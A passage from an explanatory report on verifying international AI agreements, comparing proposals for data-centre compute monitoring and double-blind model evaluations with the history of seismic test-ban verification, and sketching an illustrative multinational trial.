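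A trial in August 2026 came closer to international verification, though it tested a model rather than monitoring a data centre. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI verification research institute, test one of its smaller Gemini models. Normally, either the testers hand over their questions, which the company could use to prepare its model, or the company hands over the model. In this trial the parties first approved the code. The encrypted questions and model then went into a secure computing environment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

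OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which neither of the two testers could see the model and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the test. The trial shows that organisations in different countries can use such a system when they all want it to work. But it ran on Google's own cloud, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this kind of confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every state. An agreement would also require proof that the tested model was the one in use.

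### Where the field stands on the seismic scale

AI verification has many paper designs and a few early prototypes. The table compares it with seismic monitoring.

| Stage | Seismic monitoring | AI verification by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper design | Geneva control system, 1958; the Group's first full report, 1978 | The MIRI, RAND and Oxford reports; Cankaya's system design |
| Prototype at one site | NORESS array, 1985 | Lucid's testbed and Amodo's pilot, both in progress |
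| Joint measurement between rivals | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | No known example |
| Multinational trial | The Group's technical tests, from 1984 | No trial of data-centre monitoring; one model evaluation involving Singapore |

The Group could base its trials on existing seismic stations. Data centres have meters and security cameras, but these do not routinely produce evidence that a foreign government could trust.

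The field is also small. In August 2026 Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on it. He put total spending on technical research for international agreements at less than £15 million. In 1959 the Berkner panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, in 1959 dollars. Milton's figures are rough, and he admits that his company would benefit from the British programme he proposes.

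Public funding for treaty verification is scarce. Lucid's host institute receives government money, and the British research agency ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, but for work on security and trust between AI agents, not agreements between states. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology. Milton wants governments to hold joint experiments in 2027, modelled on the American-Soviet experiment of 1988.

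Any such experiment between rivals would have to include China, where there is little sign of technical work to build on. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed plans for verifying AI treaties. The participants found that China had an emerging AI safety community but essentially nobody working on treaty verification. They disagreed about whether a tested, ready-to-use system would change political leaders' decisions. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing ahead, while others thought governments currently saw more to gain than to fear from faster AI development.

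## Would a scientific expert group work for AI? The proposals and the objections

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI without agreeing to verify anything. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026) points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. The Conference on Disarmament set up the Group in 1976, when it had no test-ban negotiations under way either.

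### Who has proposed joint work before a treaty

The proposal closest to the Group comes from Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the American website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) cites the Group as evidence that shared technical testing can precede political agreement. He wants government agencies, AI laboratories, hardware security experts, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to test possible monitoring systems. They would measure what each system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The work could start with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in short cycles that the experts could keep revising.

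Daley calls the Group an imperfect model because its work took two decades and it already had arms control institutions around it. Daley's article is more a sketch of joint testing than a plan for a standing body, and Daley does not say who would nominate the experts or whom they would report to. The Conference settled both questions for the Group at the start.

Others cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a precedent, compares four areas of safety research, and concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for joint work. Amodo cites both the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, and its head wants governments to run joint experiments in 2027. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in the newsletter article *Trust,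 but P(verify)*, advises AI researchers to prepare the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an "expert verification exchange".

The most recent proposal has both Chinese and Western authors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the United States and China could prepare for more capable AI by developing verification methods that both trust. They expect that finding acceptable methods will take further testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

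Some proposals would start within one country. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification project in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nvidia would help develop security hardware under a defence contract, and the laboratory might collaborate with similar efforts abroad. This plan resembles Project Vela more than the Group. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal authorities and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

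Two further proposals start from a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. They borrow the idea of a permanent monitoring network, with inspections as a backup, from the test-ban treaty. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and readings that operators volunteer.

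### The argument for starting early

Trials find faults that paper studies miss. Baker and colleagues rated possible mechanisms for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed and cost, using a literature review and 18 expert interviews to check their findings. That is a sensible start, but the Group's 1978 design also looked workable on paper, and in the 1984 test a quarter of the data did not reach any data centre, probably for mainly organisational reasons. False alarms are an obvious gap in the AI research, because nobody can learn from interviews how often a power meter will wrongly suggest a secret training run.

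A tested system might also shorten negotiations. Cankaya expects the rules governments negotiate to depend largely on what they can verify, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that detailed proposals give negotiators something concrete to work on. The test-ban negotiators adopted much of the Group's design, although they spent most of their effort on disputes it could not settle.

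The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, goes further and attributes nuclear non-proliferation largely to verification technology. Panda holds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expects the same with AI. The history of seismic verification supports Panda's view. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked for in 1963, but multilateral negotiations did not begin for another quarter of a century.

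The third argument is that rivals can share verification work without sharing weapons or models. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A lower risk of accidents benefited both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

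Joint AI research risks speeding up AI development everywhere, helping a rival catch up, or exposing secrets. A partner could also hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment, which is a serious problem for a monitoring system. Software may reduce the risk to secrets. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on data they kept private from one another.

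This approach has some Chinese support. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, favours replicable tests by third parties and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's data or its weights (the numbers it has learned). An article by one scholar is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. Joint work might also help in finding that out, if the Soviet experience is a guide. Steiger (2019), in *Joint Verification Experiment*, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying he was certain that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

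*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that publishing verification research can also help evaders. Daley would keep some tests public and give the sensitive ones to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep its methods secret. Outsiders would have to take more on trust than they did with the Group, whose reports described its methods and failures in detail.

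### Computation leaves few traces outside the building

Little can be learned about AI from a distance, so most of the useful evidence would come from equipment that the monitored country had let in. An AI group therefore could not start the way the seismologists did, by pooling recordings that members were already making.

Daley points out that a large training run is still a fairly visible industrial event, and arms control has worked before for activities inside buildings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They checked every departing vehicle for SS-20 missiles, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had banned, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

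The same treaty produced a closer parallel to AI. It banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI inspectors would also have to measure one agreed property of a machine whose owner wanted to keep the rest secret. But the Soviet Union and the United States accepted these checks as part of a treaty. Until there is a treaty on AI, governments are unlikely to open their most sensitive data centres, so early trials would have to use computers with nothing secret on them.

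### Nobody has defined a dangerous capability

Whether an explosion happened is a question of fact, and inspectors can test for sarin, a nerve agent. AI inspectors might instead have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers and arms control specialists to collaborate formally on military AI. But they concede that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on, which trained experts can check independently. Methods for studying a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

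They also describe the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. After decades of negotiation it still has no formal verification regime, partly because most biological research has both civilian and military uses. Daley adds that disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls contributed.

One reply is that an agreement could limit something measurable, such as compute, and the experts could test how well they can measure it. Seismologists also used a proxy when they checked a limit on yield by measuring magnitude. Once they had calibrated their formula for converting magnitude to yield at a test site, it remained valid because the rock there didn't change.

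The relationship between compute and capability, by contrast, keeps changing as algorithms improve. An expert group could establish whether monitors can measure a run of a given size to within 10 per cent. Governments would need a separate way to update the limit.

### Competing companies hold the knowledge

Seismologists had good reasons to exchange data even without a test ban, because they all studied earthquakes. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and compete with one another. These companies also pay much better than international organisations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

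Seismology was less open at first than this comparison suggests, and funding from Project Vela helped create the community from which governments later drew the Group's members. AI researchers already have more contact across borders than seismologists had then. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. The pay gap may also matter less for an expert group than for an inspectorate, because much of the work needs specialists in networks, cryptography and hardware security who do not need to know how to build a leading model.

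It is less clear who would represent China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese government bodies with a stake in AI, including the armed forces, and finds that none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. It predicts that the United States and China will develop several overlapping arrangements over at least one or two years, possibly including technical channels between expert bodies. The Group began with Romania as its only Warsaw Pact member and designed its first system without China or France. An AI group could also start with whichever countries were willing, but trials without American and Chinese experts would leave out the two governments that most need to trust the results.

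### Twenty years is too long

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 are still largely adequate, but that AI inspectors would have to revise their rules continually because AI capabilities change so much every 6 to 24 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its proposed scheme would be technically sufficient today, but predicts that advances in AI will weaken it.

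The Group's twenty years overstate how long the engineering took, because the work went much faster once governments wanted results. The Group had decided on a single data centre by August 1992, and the third technical test was in full operation 29 months later. Even that pace would be slow for AI, because at METR's rate the time horizon would double eight times in 29 months, a 256-fold increase.

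As AI models become more capable, some monitoring devices will become obsolete more slowly than others. Power meters and network taps measure the hardware, which data centres keep for years. Cankaya designed a system that technicians could quickly add to existing data centres, and governments could quickly expand the incomplete system that Baker recommends. More capable AI could help engineers build and check such equipment, although it could also help evaders.

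The pace of AI development is a stronger objection to rules based on capabilities, or on a fixed amount of compute, than to research on measuring what chips are doing. It also affects how to organise that research. Lucid's two-server testbed is due to take 18 months, so a multinational trial that had to produce results within a year would need to use equipment that already works, as the Group did when it sent its first data over the weather network.

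### The inspection numbers of 1963 and limits on compute

Daley's article opens with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering three. Seismology narrowed the reasonable range, but each government's figure was a political judgement rather than a number seismologists had calculated. Each had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, given that an inspection could resolve a suspicious event but also give the inspectors a chance to spy.

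Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. The run could then go ahead, but an undeclared run of that size would violate the agreement. Companies would have to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access when they did not match.

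The purpose would be to give warning, so both countries could continue to develop AI. Daley thinks this could appeal to rivals who fear being surprised. It would not appeal to a country that expected even a temporary lead to bring a lasting advantage, because that country would gain more from secrecy.

The article then describes three problems taken from arms control research. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access needed to confirm compliance also reveals a country's weaknesses. To check the size of a training run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

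Better analysis makes this problem worse because it extracts more from data that look harmless. A series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what others might learn from its data in future.

The third problem, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is who decides when monitoring is good enough. Decoupling was a real way to hide a test, but its importance depended on assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same with compute, where some objections will expose real defects and others will come from people who want no agreement and present every conceivable evasion as proof that verification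 is impossible.

Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents in the rival country use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

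The history of the test ban supports the point about political judgement but does not really support this last step. American demands fell from about twenty inspections a year to seven between 1960 and 1963, as seismology improved. But seismologists could improve their instruments without going further into Soviet territory, while AI monitors would often need more access to improve theirs. The loop is plausible for AI but remains a prediction.

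Some wider evidence suggests that politics influences how strict verification becomes. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights, scored 36. The START I treaty scored highest, at 59; Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the ability to demand strict checks of the other. The researchers attribute the exceptions to political conditions. Their explanation is reasonable but untested, because they chose the scoring weights themselves and had no separate measure of those conditions.

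To verify a limit on compute, governments would have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. They would also need a rule for adding up the compute used in a run divided among several companies or countries. Quick detection matters because a model can be copied. If a secret run takes 90 days and monitors review their data every three months, they may discover it only when the model is finished.

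Checks on samples of a data centre's records could produce a new version of the 1963 dispute. More checks give a better chance of finding a false record, but each one sends more of a country's secret work to a facility where its rival has equipment. Experts can calculate the chance of discovery for any number of checks, but governments would have to decide how high it must be to deter cheating.

Daley suggests two ways to slow the loop. The first, which he calls filterability, is for designers to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The second is to test claims about evasion under conditions agreed in advance, with independent replication and published margins of error, so that demands for more access have to rest on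 evidence.

The Group's mandate similarly separated evidence from judgement, but any government could accept the experts' figures and still reject a treaty.

### An illustration: a first technical test for AI

The following illustrative test combines current proposals with features of the Group's own trials. Ten countries each provide a small cluster of AI chips running publicly available models, so there are no secrets to protect. For eight weeks, about as long as the recording period in 1984, each country reports daily what its chips are doing. Some reports are deliberately false, and three data centres try to identify them.

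Part of the reporting format could come from nuclear inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. One is a hardware inventory report that lists a data centre's chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec thinks compulsory reports are hard to achieve at present because no authority can demand them. Krawec considers voluntary reporting more feasible, and countries would join this test voluntarily.

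| Element | In the illustration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experts nominated by ten governments, with chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists | The Group's membership rules; Daley's list of participants |
| Mandate | Measure what the system detects, and leave governments to decide whether it is adequate | The Group's mandate of 1976 |
| Declared every day | Chips present, hours spent on training and on answering requests, power use, fingerprints of network traffic | Level I data; Krawec's inventory reports; the network taps proposed by Cankaya |
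| Supplied on request | The original records, so that a data centre can repeat the calculation | Level II data |
| Analysis | Three data centres work separately and list suspected undeclared training runs | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington in 1984 |
| Known violations | The evaluator secretly tells sites when to start undeclared runs, and of what size | Lucid's red team; the independent list of events that NORSAR used in 1991 |
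| Leak test | Another team tries to work out each site's projects from its daily reports | Daley's filterability |
| Evaluator | An institute that runs no cluster or data centre, controls the test plan and publishes failures | The third technical test's separate evaluators; the red team described by Amodo |

The simplest measure of success is whether the reports arrive in a form computers can read. In 1984 computers needed help to process nearly half the messages. Modern systems should do far better, so it would be reasonable to aim for 99 per cent of messages processed without help.

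To test detection, the evaluator could have each of the ten sites carry out three undeclared runs of the same size, 30 in all. If the system's true detection rate was 90 per cent, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that the rate was above 90 per cent. This assumes the results are independent, which is doubtful if all the sites use the same equipment and share its weaknesses. Repeating the exercise with smaller runs would show roughly the size at which detection begins to fail. NORSAR made a similar estimate for small explosions in Scandinavia.

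False alarms need a separate measure. Ten sites over 56 days give 560 daily reports, and if the centres analysing them wrongly flag 1 per cent, they will raise five or six false alarms. That seems tolerable beside 30 real violations, but the same error rate across 1,000 monitored data centres would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year, perhaps without a single real violation. Seismologists faced the same problem because earthquakes far outnumbered nuclear tests, so they needed ways to safely dismiss nearly everything they recorded.

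The evaluator would also record how long each warning took and how closely the three lists agreed before the data centres saw one another's results. That comparison was not possible in the last two weeks of the 1984 test.

As in 1984, the experts should not estimate a general detection threshold from the results. Small clusters with cooperative owners are a poor guide to a site with 100,000 chips, and the test would not include a search for hidden data centres. A second round could add a larger site and let its operator choose how to cheat. The participants would have to start that round within months of the first to keep to the short cycles that Daley recommends, whereas the Group waited more than six years between its first two tests.
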